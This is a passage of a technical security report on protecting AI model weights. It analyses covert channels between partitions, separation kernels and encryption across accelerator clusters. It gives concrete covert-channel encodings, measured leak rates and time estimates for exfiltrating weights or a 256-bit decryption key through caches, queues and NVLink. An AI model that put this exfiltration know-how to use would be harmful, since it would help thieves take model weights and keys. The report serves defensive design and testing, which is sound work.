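A company could measure how much separation it needs by putting a sending program in the execution partition and a receiving program in the request-handling partition of a real AI server. Engineers would try to signal through each shared part: caches, memory, the link between sockets, and the accelerators' connections. They would repeat the tests with the two programs on the same core, on different cores, on different sockets, and with request handling on a separate network card. If the signal disappeared when the programs ran on different sockets, even while the accelerators were busy, separate sockets would be a reasonable boundary against known attacks. If it disappeared only with the separate card, the company should buy the card. Processor makers change timing behaviour through firmware updates, so engineers would have to repeat the tests after each one.

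Measurements can't rule out channels that nobody has thought of. Ruling them out would take a server processor with an instruction like fence.t and fixed shares of memory bandwidth, along with a proof that its circuits isolate programs in every clock cycle. A finished seL4 proof on Cheshire would show that the software side of this isolation is possible. Processor makers would then have to decide whether enough customers would accept somewhat slower memory in exchange for the hardware side.

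## Whether covert channels could carry out a whole model

Kernels can't yet close every timing channel on a server processor, so partitions on an AI host will still have some ways to send signals that the flow policy forbids. The risk depends on how many bits per second these channels carry and how many bits the attacker needs. A channel too slow to leak a terabyte of weights, which is 8 trillion bits, could still leak the 256-bit key that decrypts them.

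### Storage channels, timing channels and noise

In a storage channel, the sender changes something the system stores and the receiver detects the change. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US government guide for vendors and evaluators, gives the example of a table that an operating system uses to track files. The sender opens files until the table is full to send a 1, or leaves some space to send a 0. The receiver then tries to open a file of its own and learns the bit from whether it gets an error, without either program reading the other's files.

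In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes. Suppose two processors share a path to memory. At agreed moments, the sender reads memory constantly to send a 1 or does nothing to send a 0. The receiver times a fixed set of its own reads, which take longer when the sender is active. Gligor pointed out that giving each processor its own cache doesn't remove this channel, because the sender and receiver can fill their caches and keep competing for memory.

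A channel is covert only in relation to a flow policy. Levin and colleagues note that the covert-channel requirements in the US protection profile for separation kernels would be meaningless without its rules on which partitions may send to which. A covert channel bypasses the guard, whereas data hidden in a model's answers travels over a permitted channel, where the guard can at least limit it.

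The capacity of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information without errors. Noise lowers it. If other programs also use the memory, the receiver misreads some bits, and the sender has to add redundant ones so that the receiver can correct the mistakes. Suppose that the sender transmits *r* bits a second and each has an independent probability *e* of arriving flipped. The capacity is then

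*C* = *r*[1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)].

An error rate of 8.8% leaves 57% of the original data rate. At 50% nothing is left, because the receiver could do as well by guessing. Gligor reports that other programs can cut a channel's capacity by up to about 75%, but the machine won't always be busy, so evaluators have to assume that only the sender and receiver are running.

### How an evaluation analyses covert channels

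Analysts first list everything that partitions share, often in a table with a row for each system call and a column for each shared variable. They mark which calls can change each variable and which can reveal its value. If one partition can change a variable and another can observe it, that variable is a potential channel.

They then look for a practical way to signal through it, and many candidates fail. In Secure Xenix, a Unix-like system that Gligor used for examples, starting a new process changes a counter in the table of open files, but a sender can't encode a message in that change.

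Next they estimate the capacity. If the sender and receiver take turns on one processor, a simple estimate is

*B* = 1 / (*T*ₛ + *T*ᵣ + 2*T*꜀),

where *T*ₛ is the average time to set a bit, *T*ᵣ the time to read it and prepare for the next one, and *T*꜀ the time to switch programs. For the file-table channel on an IBM PS/2, these were 3.05, 12.1 and 3 milliseconds, which gives about 47 bits a second. Another Secure Xenix channel, which signalled through whether a directory was empty, carried only about half a bit a second.

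Finally, the developers close each channel, slow it down or document it. They can close the file-table channel by giving each partition its own table, though some of the space may then go unused. They can slow it by delaying the error that reports a full table. Ordinary programs rarely see that error, so the delay barely slows them. Another method randomises the clocks that programs can read, which slowed one VAX system by 5% to 6%. Auditing may deter people from using the channels that remain, but a sender can encrypt the data first, so auditors can't tell from the log what leaked. Auditing is also impractical for some timing channels, such as the one through shared memory.

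*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the US Defense Department's standard for trusted computers (the Orange Book), classed covert channel rates above 100 bits a second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It considered rates below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to audit, where possible, any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

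Gligor wrote that the two lower thresholds didn't follow from any specific policy and that the right limit depends on the secret. For an archive of 10,000 satellite images, 10,000 bits a second might be tolerable. At that rate, an attacker could leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the archive, and auditors would probably notice such a long theft. But a 64-bit encryption key could leak in under 11 minutes at 0.1 bits a second.

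The covert channel analysis requirement in the later Separation Kernel Protection Profile, which INTEGRITY-178B had to meet, set no maximum rate. It required a systematic search for channels and estimates of their worst-case capacity, and NSA evaluators then tested some of the results. If the data was too valuable to risk a leak through a remaining channel, the programs running on the kernel needed about the same assurance as the kernel itself, roughly EAL6.

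The general Common Criteria were less explicit. *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile* (Nguyen, Levin and Irvine, 2006) found that version 3.0 in effect required a product to have no covert channels, but didn't make clear who had to look for them.

### The channels in ARINC 653

An attempted proof can find channels that a manual search misses. In *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication* (2015), Zhao, Sanán and colleagues formally specified ARINC 653's communication services exactly as the standard describes them. They then tried to prove that partitions could influence one another only as the policy allows, but the proof failed at the queuing ports.

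The standard doesn't allow a queuing port to lose messages, so the sender gets an error when the queue is full. Partition B can use this error to signal partition A, even if A may send to B but B may not send to A. A fills the queue. B then removes a message to signal a 1 or leaves the queue full to signal a 0, and A learns the bit by trying to send again.

Zhao and colleagues considered three remedies: making the queue unlimited, making the sender wait, or discarding messages. An unlimited queue would let a program use up the machine's memory, and the sender couldn't be made to wait because their model didn't allow a communication call to block a partition. They therefore changed the specification so that when the queue is full, the kernel discards the message without telling the sender.

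The full queue is one of the six channels that Zhao and colleagues reported in 2017. The table lists all six, with the results for VxWorks 653 and two open-source kernels, XtratuM and POK.

| Channel | How a partition could signal | Where it appears | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full queue | Empty a queue or leave it full | Standard and all three kernels | Discard messages when the queue is full |
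| Unchecked port numbers | Guess another partition's port number and use the port | Standard, VxWorks 653 | Check who owns the port |
| Shared port numbering | Create ports, which changes the next number another partition gets | VxWorks 653, possible under the standard | Assign the numbers in advance |
| Flexible scheduling | Go idle or stay busy, which changes when others run | Possible in VxWorks 653 and XtratuM | Switch off the flexible scheduler |
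| Shared process numbering | Create processes, with the same effect as creating ports | Possible under the standard | Number each partition's processes separately |
| Unchecked process numbers | Stop or start another partition's process | Standard, VxWorks 653 | Check who owns the process |

These remedies removed the channels from the formal specification, but a customer would still have to ask whether a vendor had made the same changes in its kernel.

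The full-queue channel would matter on the seven-partition AI host. Request handling sends prompts to execution, and answers are supposed to return only through the guard. If the prompts go through a queuing port, malicious code in execution could signal by timing when it takes the next one. Request handling, which controls the network card, would receive the bits without their passing through the guard. If it tried to send 1,000 messages a second, the channel could carry up to 1,000 bits a second. Discarding prompts would close the channel, but users would have to resend some of them. Request handling could instead send prompts at a fixed rate that execution can always keep up with, as long as the kernel enforces that rate and never reports whether the queue is full.

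### Measured rates

Ge and colleagues measured hardware channels on seL4 by sending a long series of symbols and calculating how much information the receiver's timings gave about each one. Because a small result can occur by chance, they repeated the calculation 100 times with the timings randomly shuffled, which breaks any real connection with the symbols. They counted a channel as real only if the original result was higher than chance would explain.

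In one test on an x86 processor, two partitions had separate parts of the cache but shared one copy of the kernel. The sender signalled through its choice of system calls and conveyed 0.79 bits per symbol. With time slots of 1 millisecond, the sender gets 500 turns a second, so the channel carries about 395 bits a second. Time protection cut this to 0.0006 bits per symbol, or about 0.3 bits a second. Ge and colleagues treat any channel below 0.001 bits per symbol as closed or negligible.

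*Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) reports a covert channel that carried 833 bits a second through the data cache of a RISC-V core running seL4 without time protection. It describes the encoding as primitive and suggests that a better one could be significantly faster. Wistoff and colleagues later found that the methods available on the unmodified processor reduced this channel but couldn't close it. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) examined six Intel and Arm processors and found that most channels conveyed several bits per symbol, and that some stayed open even after the researchers had used every clearing operation the hardware offered.

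Software caches can carry signals too. *A Case Study on Covert Channel Establishment via Software Caches* (2015) describes a channel that sent 2 bits a second through a shared cache of disk blocks in a high-assurance system. Clearing the cache at fixed intervals disrupted the channel, and a version of the channel hardened against interference took three times as long to send the same message.

Two channels reported in 2025 are much faster. *Shield Bash* describes one through the shared cache of an Intel Xeon server processor, which carried 48,000 bits (6 kilobytes) a second with 0.3% errors. The channel exploits a proposed defence that disguises the timing of cache reads, and the researchers imitated the defence's delays in software. *NVBleed* describes one over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. The sender signalled by creating traffic on the link, and reached 1,880 bits a second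 on Google Cloud and 1,390 on an older DGX-1 server. The error rate on the DGX-1 was 8.8%, which reduces its capacity to about 790 bits a second by the formula above.

In the NVLink tests, both programs ran inside the same virtual machine, so the results don't show that the signal crosses a boundary between partitions. The risk would arise if the research tools had a GPU on the same NVLink network as the execution partition's GPUs.

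The table shows how long one channel would need at each rate, ignoring errors.

| Channel or threshold | Bits per second | 1 terabyte of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book audit threshold | 0.1 | 2.5 million years | 43 minutes |
| seL4 with time protection | 0.3 | 845,000 years | 14 minutes |
| Orange Book "acceptable" threshold | 1 | 253,500 years | 4.3 minutes |
| Orange Book "high" threshold | 100 | 2,535 years | 2.6 seconds |
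| seL4, shared copy of the kernel | 395 | 642 years | 0.6 seconds |
| RISC-V data cache | 833 | 304 years | 0.3 seconds |
| NVLink on Google Cloud | 1,880 | 135 years | 0.14 seconds |
| Xeon shared cache | 48,000 | 5.3 years | 5 milliseconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 1,000,000 | 93 days | Under 1 millisecond |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1,000,000,000 | 2.2 hours | Under 1 microsecond |

Each measured rate comes from one attack on one machine, so none of them is an upper limit. A designer should plan for at least the rate in the megabit row.

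### How far size protects the weights

For most of the measured rates, a single host would be obsolete long before it had leaked the whole model. An attacker could try to get around this limit in several ways.

Compression helps only by a fixed factor. If the model stores each weight in 16 bits, an attacker could round the weights to 4 bits before sending them, which would quarter the file size but make the copy somewhat worse. At 100 bits a second, the theft would still take more than 600 years. Through the Xeon channel, it would take 16 months instead of 5.3 years, a delay that a patient government might accept.

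Stealing part of the file is usually less useful. Each satellite image in Gligor's archive has some value by itself, but a model's layers depend on one another, so a tenth of the weights doesn't make a model with a tenth of the ability. An exception is an adapter, a small file that records how fine-tuning changed an existing model. A 100-megabyte adapter would take less than five hours to send through the Xeon channel and would be valuable to an attacker who already had the base model.

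An attack that uses many hosts is a more serious threat. A company that serves a model to the public may run identical copies on thousands of machines, so a flaw planted in one software update could compromise them all. If each of 1,000 hosts sent a different thousandth of the file, the attacker would have the whole terabyte in under two days through a channel like the Xeon one, or in seven weeks at the NVLink rate. Gligor noted that the capacities of parallel channels add up, but that the Orange Book didn't require evaluators to consider this. An analysis of a single host would therefore miss the combined capacity.

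Size doesn't protect small secrets such as algorithms. A training method that fits in 1,000 characters of code, or 8,000 bits, would leak in 80 seconds at 100 bits a second and in a little over two hours at the rate the Orange Book found acceptable.

### The decryption key

The smallest valuable secret on the host is the key that decrypts the weights. An attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights from a storage server, where they may have had weaker protection because they were encrypted, needs only the key's 256 bits. A covert channel of 100 bits a second can carry them in under 3 seconds, and the 0.3 bits a second left under time protection would carry them in about 14 minutes.

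Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits a second for keys that expire after an eight-hour session, so that a key would be useless by the time it leaked. This doesn't work for weights, because even if the company encrypts its own file with a new key, the old key will still open the stolen copy.

The company can instead limit how long the key is on the host. If the loading partition holds it for ten minutes and the kernel then erases it, a channel of 0.1 bits a second could carry only 60 of the 256 bits, and nobody could guess the remaining 196. At 1 bit a second, the whole key would leak within the ten minutes. An accelerator that decrypts the weights itself would keep the key off the host's processor.

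To use a covert channel, the attacker would need malicious code in the key-release or loading software, which is small enough to check closely. A side-channel attack doesn't require malicious code in the program that holds the key, as the attack on GnuPG showed, so no untrusted program should run on the same processor while the key is there.

### A way out of the building

A covert channel between partitions only moves the data to another part of the same machine. The attacker still has to get it off the machine, most likely through the partition that handles requests. On a public service, that partition could disguise the stolen data as encrypted answers and send it to an attacker's account.

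A cap on the bandwidth of all data leaving the site, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, would help most against many hosts leaking in parallel. A cap of 250 kilobits a second wouldn't slow a single host leaking 48 kilobits a second. But 1,000 such hosts would leak 48 megabits a second, and the cap would lengthen the theft from two days to a year. The key would still get out in about a millisecond, and an insider could still carry the data out on a disk.

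### Setting and testing a limit

A company could work out the highest covert-channel rate it can tolerate. If the weights are *S* bits long, stay valuable for *T* seconds and run on *N* hosts, the covert channels on each host must together carry less than *S*/(*NT*) bits a second. For a terabyte that stays valuable for two years, the limit is about 127,000 bits a second on one host, or 127 on each of 1,000 hosts. The lower figure is close to the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate. Every unprotected hardware channel in the table is faster than 127 bits a second, but the seL4 channel with time protection is several hundred times slower.

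The company could then give a skilled team control of execution and request handling on several production servers with their accelerators running. The team would use every channel at once, with the best encoding it could devise, and the company would compare the total rate with the limit. A total above the limit would show that size alone doesn't protect the model. A total far below it would be encouraging, though another team might find a faster channel.

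The key needs a separate test. The company could load the model repeatedly with dummy keys while the team, controlling only request handling, tried to recover one. If the team recovered any key, the company would have to load the model on hardware that runs nothing untrusted, even if the weights leaked very slowly.

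## Whether the guarantees extend across a cluster

A separation kernel controls one computer, but the example model doesn't fit on one. With confidential computing on, its terabyte of weights needs at least 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a standard server holds eight. The execution partition therefore has to cover two servers, each with its own kernel. Neither kernel controls the other server's memory or the cable between the servers.

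The two servers also have to exchange data constantly. Operators usually give each server a consecutive set of layers, so the first server passes its results to the second for every token. Within a server, each GPU multiplies by its own slice of each layer's weights, and the GPUs must add up their partial results before any can continue. A partition that spans machines has to protect these links without slowing them much.

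### The Partitioning Communication System

MILS designers planned early for systems of several machines. In 2004 Vanfleet and Beckwith described the Partitioning Communication System (PCS), software that joins MILS computers, or nodes. Aviation Today's *MILS Operating Systems Safety and Security* (2006) describes PCS as middleware that extends the separation kernel's control to communication between systems.

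The PCS runs in its own partitions on each node. The kernel gives ordinary partitions no other route to the network, so every message has to pass through the PCS, which encrypts it and hands it to the network driver. This eases Rushby's concern about having to trust the drivers at both ends of a cable, because a driver that handles only encrypted messages can delay or drop them but can't read them.

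For two partitions on different machines to behave like partitions on one, five conditions must hold:

1. **Identity.** Each machine proves which machine it is, using a secret key that nobody can copy.
2. **Attestation.** Each machine checks the other's kernel, communication software and flow policy.
3. **Key exchange.** The two ends agree on a fresh key for each channel and tie it to the attestation. Otherwise an attacker could show an honest machine's attestation and then connect a different machine.
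4. **Encrypted and ordered messages.** Encryption hides the contents, an authentication code exposes changes, and a counter exposes repeated, missing or reordered messages.
5. **Uniform traffic.** The size, timing and destination of messages reveal nothing about the data.

The second condition includes a check that the servers' flow policies agree. Suppose server A's policy lets execution send to channel 7 on the assumption that it leads to the guard. If server B's policy connects channel 7 to the research tools, the weights bypass the guard even though both kernels enforce their tables correctly.

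The fifth condition matters because encryption doesn't hide whether a message was sent. If execution may send one message each millisecond, malicious code could signal up to 1,000 bits a second to a compromised network switch by sending or skipping each message. The patent *Partitioning communication system* addresses this by giving each channel a fixed allowance and letting the PCS change the amount, timing and size of the traffic. With an allowance of 100 kilobytes per millisecond, for example, the PCS would add 80 kilobytes of padding to a 20-kilobyte message. The switch would receive the same amount of traffic every millisecond, but the channel would use 100 megabytes a second even when idle.

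The patent also covers blocking replayed messages and clearing leftover data from shared resources. It describes the PCS as designed to meet requirements equivalent to EAL7, which is not the same as being certified.

### What D-MILS built

The European project D-MILS (Distributed MILS) ran from 2012 to 2015 and built a working platform of this kind. CORDIS's *Project description*, an EU summary, presents it as the first chance for an application's architecture to span several computers seamlessly. In *Distributed MILS (D-MILS) Specification, Analysis, Deployment, and Assurance of Distributed Critical Systems*, Rueß and Tonetta (2015) write that each node ran the LynxSecure separation kernel and a networking component, and that a time-triggered Ethernet network connected the nodes.

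In a time-triggered network, the switches and network cards share a clock and follow a schedule that engineers fix in advance. An important message has its own slot, so other programs can't delay it by sending more data. Fixed time slots on a processor similarly keep programs from delaying each other. D-MILS planned the network and processor schedules together.

Writing matching settings by hand for every kernel, card and switch is error-prone. D-MILS's *D5.2 Configuration Compiler* (2014) explains how the project automated this. An engineer describes the components, the permitted flows and the available hardware. The compiler then searches for an arrangement that fits, and separate adapters translate the result into settings for LynxSecure and the network. D-MILS's *Project Reports* describes a check that reconstructs the system model from the finished settings and compares it with the original.

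The security argument is compositional, meaning engineers derive the properties of the whole system from those of its parts. Each component has a contract that guarantees some behaviour if the component's environment meets an assumption. Rueß and Tonetta's example is a device that sends a user's commands to either a high-security or a low-security computer. Its contract assumes that the user switches to "high" before entering a secret command, and guarantees that no secret command reaches the low-security computer. Software tools then check whether the contracts together imply the property required of the whole system.

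The tools could check transitive noninterference, but a guard needs the intransitive kind. Rueß and Tonetta expected the structure of the model to guarantee intransitive noninterference. For an AI cluster, someone would still have to show that the real kernels and network enforce that structure.

The D-MILS project had two demonstrators, a voice system for air traffic control and a small electricity grid. Its *D7.1 Industrial Evaluation* (2015), by the Munich institute fortiss, covers the grid, which had four components: two households that both produced and used electricity, a coordinator, and an administrator's program. The engineers required the administrator's program to run on a different machine from the households. Given three machines, the compiler put the households and coordinator on one and the administrator's program on another, and left the third empty.

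Messages made a round trip in under a millisecond, which the evaluators judged fast enough for real-time control. Initial setup of the platform took more than a person-month. The evaluators estimated that the compiler saved two to three days in total, mostly because engineers didn't have to learn the separate tools for configuring the network and the kernels. They could test only the first half of the compiler, because the steps that write and install the settings files were unfinished.

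The evaluators found the platform suitable for the equipment in one house but not for a whole neighbourhood. Adding a house could mean reprogramming every switch and network card, and the grid would stop until every house had the new settings. They concluded that the technology suited highly dependable control systems, such as those in aircraft, and recommended extending it to systems that change while running. AI clusters also change while running, because operators regularly replace failed accelerators and move jobs between machines.

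### Links that bypass the host kernel

The PCS can enforce its rules because every message passes through it, but AI clusters get much of their speed by letting messages bypass the host's software.

Between servers, they use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which works roughly like this:

1. A program asks its network card's driver to register a block of memory. The card returns a key for that block.
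2. The program gives the address and key to a program on another server.
3. The second program puts a read or write request in a queue, and its own card collects the request directly.
4. The first server's card checks the key and reads or writes the block, which can be in a GPU's memory.

The kernels help set up RDMA transfers but don't handle the transfers themselves. A separation kernel could still decide which blocks a program may register, and use the IOMMU to confine the network card to buffers that hold intermediate results and never weights. After setup, the card checks the transfers, so its firmware becomes part of the trusted computing base. The key is also weak protection. In InfiniBand, a common network for RDMA, it is 32 bits long and crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption.

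NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, leaves the host even less control. A program on one GPU can read another GPU's memory almost as if it were local. The data never crosses the PCIe bus, so the host's IOMMU can't block it. The GPUs' page tables and the settings of the NVLink switches determine which memory each GPU can reach, and both depend on NVIDIA's drivers and firmware.

Programs mostly use these links for collective operations, in which a group of accelerators combines or shares data. The most common one, all-reduce, adds up a list of numbers from every GPU and gives each GPU the total. If *n* GPUs combine lists of *S* bytes by passing pieces around a ring, each GPU sends

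2(*n* − 1)*S*/*n* bytes.

Suppose the example model has 100 layers, passes 16,384 two-byte values between layers for each token, and needs two all-reduces per layer. At 10,000 tokens a second, a group of eight GPUs running all 100 layers has to combine 65.5 gigabytes of values a second, and each GPU sends about 115 gigabytes a second. If two servers each run half the layers instead, each GPU sends about half as much, and the link between the servers carries only one set of values per token, or 328 megabytes a second.

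The speed of each exchange matters too. If each of the 200 all-reduces took a millisecond, the upper limit of the D-MILS round trip, they would add 0.2 seconds to every token, and a user would get fewer than five tokens a second.

### The bandwidth gap

The table compares the speed of one link in each direction. The first four rows use the manufacturers' rated speeds, and the fifth uses a measurement that NVIDIA reported in 2023.

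| Link | Gigabytes per second | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on a Blackwell GPU | 900 | 1.1 seconds |
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 | 2.2 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0 with 16 lanes | About 63 | 16 seconds |
| 400-gigabit network card | 50 | 20 seconds |
| Encrypted transfer between processor and H100 | About 4 | 4 minutes |
| Outgoing cap of 250 kilobits a second | 0.00003 | 1 year |

The encrypted transfer is slow because the host's processor does the encryption in software. At that rate, a PCS-style program could protect the 328 megabytes a second between the two servers. Protecting one H100's NVLink traffic at full speed would take more than 100 such programs running in parallel, so the chips have to encrypt that traffic themselves.

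Training needs more bandwidth between servers than answering prompts does. Suppose two copies of the model train on different data and exchange gradients after every step. If the gradients take up as much space as the weights, each copy sends a terabyte. This takes 1.25 seconds with 16 network cards per copy, but it would take more than four minutes through a single encrypted path at 4 gigabytes a second.

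### Encryption between accelerators

When Gu and colleagues published their study in July 2025, the current software release for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs disabled multi-GPU confidential computing. Newer software has a Protected PCIe mode that gives all eight GPUs in a Hopper server to one confidential virtual machine but leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. An attacker who attached a probe to those links could read intermediate results and any weights the GPUs were copying to each other.

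Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. NVIDIA says confidential computing on Blackwell gives nearly the same throughput as ordinary operation, but this general claim doesn't establish the overhead for a model spread over several racks. Dhar and colleagues measured low overhead on Huawei's Ascend, but their prototype used only one chip.

Encryption also conflicts with a common way of speeding up all-reduce, in which the network switches do the addition. A switch can't add numbers that only the GPUs can decrypt. The company has to trust the switches with the keys or give up the faster method.

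Encryption also does not hide traffic patterns. In many models, the exchanges are the same size for every token, which limits what an observer can learn. But a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice of parts depends on the text. If those parts are on different GPUs, an observer could learn something about the prompt from where the traffic goes, and malicious code could signal by manipulating the choice. Padding the traffic on every link to the link's maximum would hide these patterns but use up the spare capacity.

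The draft SL5 standard calls for encryption between accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data, "without host-mediated trust". On the H100, software in the confidential virtual machine negotiates the keys and checks the attestation instead. If GPUs relied on that software to identify each other, an attacker who controlled it could pass off another device as a trusted GPU and receive whatever the real GPUs sent to it.

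Direct authentication also needs a list of members. An attacker can buy a genuine accelerator and run approved firmware on it, so a manufacturer's signature doesn't show that the chip belongs to the company. The owner of the weights would have to sign a list of individual chips and update it whenever someone replaces one.

### Treating a rack as one partition

A simpler approach is to treat everything the links between accelerators connect as a single partition, instead of controlling traffic on those links. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack is a natural choice for the partition. The rack would run only the model. Request handling, the guard and the research tools would run on other machines, and all outgoing traffic would pass through the guard.

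This suits the hardware well. The guard checks answers instead of internal traffic, so it has far less data to process. Engineers can also replace a GPU without changing the flow policy outside the rack.

But a rack treated as a single partition has no internal containment. An attacker who took over one of two servers may be able to read all of the weights over NVLink or RDMA, whereas working boundaries between the hosts might limit the attacker to half. Identical hosts also share the same flaws, so one exploit could work on all of them. And the company can't safely run two models of different sensitivity in one rack, even if half of it is idle.

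The draft SL5 standard uses an even larger unit, the Weight Enclave, and requires each one to stay within a single facility. This limits training across sites, because the cap on outgoing data would force enclaves to exchange gradients on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible, and suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning that synchronises gradients once a day. A network link with several encryptors in series would be faster, but they leave open whether it could withstand attacks by a state over long distances.

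### Tests on two racks

A company could run one large model across two racks, first normally and then with attestation and encryption on every link. It should report tokens per second, all-reduce time and training step time for both runs. If encryption slowed the model by a few percent, there would be little reason to leave internal links unprotected. If it halved the speed, the company would probably have to accept the rack as its smallest partition.

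An outside team should then take control of one host and try to read a marked block of weights on another, through RDMA, NVLink and the switches' management software. If the team couldn't read the block, boundaries inside the rack would be worth keeping. The team should also install a genuine accelerator that isn't on the owner's list and see whether the others accept it. During the trial, engineers should replace failed accelerators and measure how long the cluster takes to admit the new ones. A procedure that stopped the whole cluster, as adding a house could stop the D-MILS grid, would be too disruptive for daily use.

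## Why these products stayed in defence and aviation, and what has changed

Security kernels have been on sale since the 1980s, and most customers for high-assurance ones have been armed forces, intelligence agencies and aircraft makers. If the reasons other businesses stayed away still hold, an AI company would probably run into the same problems; otherwise, their absence is a poor guide to what an AI company could do now.

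### The market that didn't appear

The Orange Book of 1983 ranked computer systems in classes from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, which required a formal proof about the design. Lipner (2015) recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the officials who ran the scheme expected vendors to begin at C2 and move up as demand for the stronger classes grew.

That demand never came. Vendors completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, but only 15 were at B2 or above, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, originally sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company dropped the formal work.

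In 1981, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a security kernel for the VAX, the company's line of shared computers. They had a prototype running by 1984, and customers were testing the product by late 1989. The test went well, and the engineers were confident of an A1 rating. But Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 because Lipner, the manager who made the decision, judged that selling it would lose money.

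By then the product had several disadvantages. It ran on a VAX model that was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The engineers had left out Ethernet to save time, and potential customers complained. Much of the market had moved from shared computers to workstations. US export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have hindered sales even to NATO allies.

Green Hills Software tried the business market in 2008, launching a company called INTEGRITY Global Security on the day it announced INTEGRITY-178B's security certificate. Green Hills promoted INTEGRITY for corporate PCs, business servers and critical infrastructure, and customers could keep their existing programs by running Windows or Linux in a virtual machine. Green Hills doesn't appear to have published sales figures for the venture, so the venture is weaker evidence than the VAX kernel. In 2011, NIAP retired the US protection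 profile used for the certificate.

### Which explanations fit

Cost is the usual explanation. An often-quoted rule of thumb puts high-assurance software at $1,000 a line, so a 10,000-line separation kernel would cost $10 million. At that rate, the VAX kernel, with almost 50,000 statements, would have cost about $50 million. seL4 was cheaper. Heiser gives 11 person-years for the first correctness proof, not counting reusable tools, while *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives a total of 20. At $200,000 per person-year, 20 person-years come to $4 million, or about $460 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines.

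These are small sums for a product that sells widely. A $10 million cost adds $10 to the price of each copy if a million are sold, but $333,000 if only 30 are. Cost therefore explains why vendors couldn't make money from a small market, but not why the market was small. Digital had already spent most of the money when it cancelled its product.

Slow evaluation is a better explanation, at least of who the remaining customers were. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, entered development in 1984 and received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Green Hills began its assurance work in 1999 and got the security certificate nine years later. Ordinary products gained speed and features during such waits, but falling behind them matters less to an aircraft maker that keeps the same computer design for decades.

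A shortage of drivers and applications certainly held seL4 back. Heiser compares the kernel to an assembly language and writes that most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several UNSW graduates. The shortage is easing. A second-year student wrote the Ethernet driver for LionsOS, a newer operating system built on seL4, in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. But a shortage of software doesn't explain why INTEGRITY stayed in defence and aviation, since it could already run Windows and Linux in 2008. A likelier obstacle is that its certificate covered only a single PowerPC card, so a business with ordinary PCs would have had to rely on the product's reputation instead.

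Closed source code explains little. Windows is closed and sold everywhere, while anyone has been able to download seL4's source since 2014.

Another possibility is that buyers couldn't tell secure products from insecure ones. If two products look equally safe, customers buy the cheaper one, and the vendor who spent money on security loses the sale. Certificates, which are supposed to show the difference, were a poor signal. Lipner writes that when people began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products held up no better under attack than others. Most of those evaluated products had low ratings, so this isn't evidence against A1 systems. Buyers' ignorance also explains the 1980s less well, because buyers then had a clear official ranking and still chose the lower classes. Government agencies would ask for strong security in a tender and then waive the requirement.

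The best evidence concerns regulation. Vendors supplied the security class that the government required and very little beyond it. In 1987 a US government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed about three evaluations a year up to 1991 and averaged more than seven a year after that, with a peak of 17 in 1994, but nobody started a new system aimed at B2 or above.

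Regulators in other industries also require assurance, and Green Hills lists medical and industrial certifications for INTEGRITY alongside the aviation ones. But these regulators' rules mostly concern accidents. Outside defence, hardly any customer had to show that a system could resist a skilled attacker.

The stronger Orange Book classes also had features that businesses didn't want. From B1 up, the system had to stop programs from passing information to users with lower clearance, even if the owner of the information wanted to share it. Lipner reports that commercial customers would not use such controls, and that a system with them proved almost unusable in a Navy experiment with secure messaging. This matters less for separation kernels, which have no such rule built in.

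Weak demand seems to have been the original problem, and slow evaluation made it worse. Low sales raised the price of each copy, and long evaluations left the product outdated, both of which lowered sales further. A 1991 report by the US National Academies described part of this cycle, noting that slow growth in the market for secure systems made vendors doubt they could profit from it.

### The kernels that did spread

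Very large numbers of people use small isolation kernels, usually without knowing it. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's phones, runs a customised version of L4, the kernel family that includes seL4. Many Android phones have pKVM, the Linux-based hypervisor that ASGARD extends. NVIDIA ships its own separation kernel inside its chips, and AWS runs the Nitro Isolation Engine under its Graviton5 instances. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, according to Heiser.

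Each of these kernels has a narrow job. The Secure Enclave protects keys and fingerprints, and NVIDIA's kernel divides a control processor among a few known programs. Neither has to run a customer's old software, so the shortage of applications doesn't matter.

One company also usually controls the kernel and the hardware under it. Amazon designed the Graviton5 processor, the Nitro cards and the engine, so it can change them together and doesn't have to freeze a version while a laboratory catches up with a new chip. Android is a partial exception, because Google develops pKVM for processors that other companies make.

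None of these companies waited for an outside certificate before shipping. Google obtained one for pKVM in 2025, at the top level of SESIP, an evaluation scheme for connected devices, but the software was already in phones by then. A certificate mainly helps a vendor persuade people outside the company, and Apple, NVIDIA and Amazon needed to persuade only their own engineers and managers.

Their customers never had to choose the kernel either. A phone buyer pays for the phone, and the manufacturer decides how much of the price to spend on isolation. This removes the demand problem that defeated Digital. It also means the sales figures are no evidence of how well the isolation works, since few buyers could have judged it.

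### Proofs written by AI

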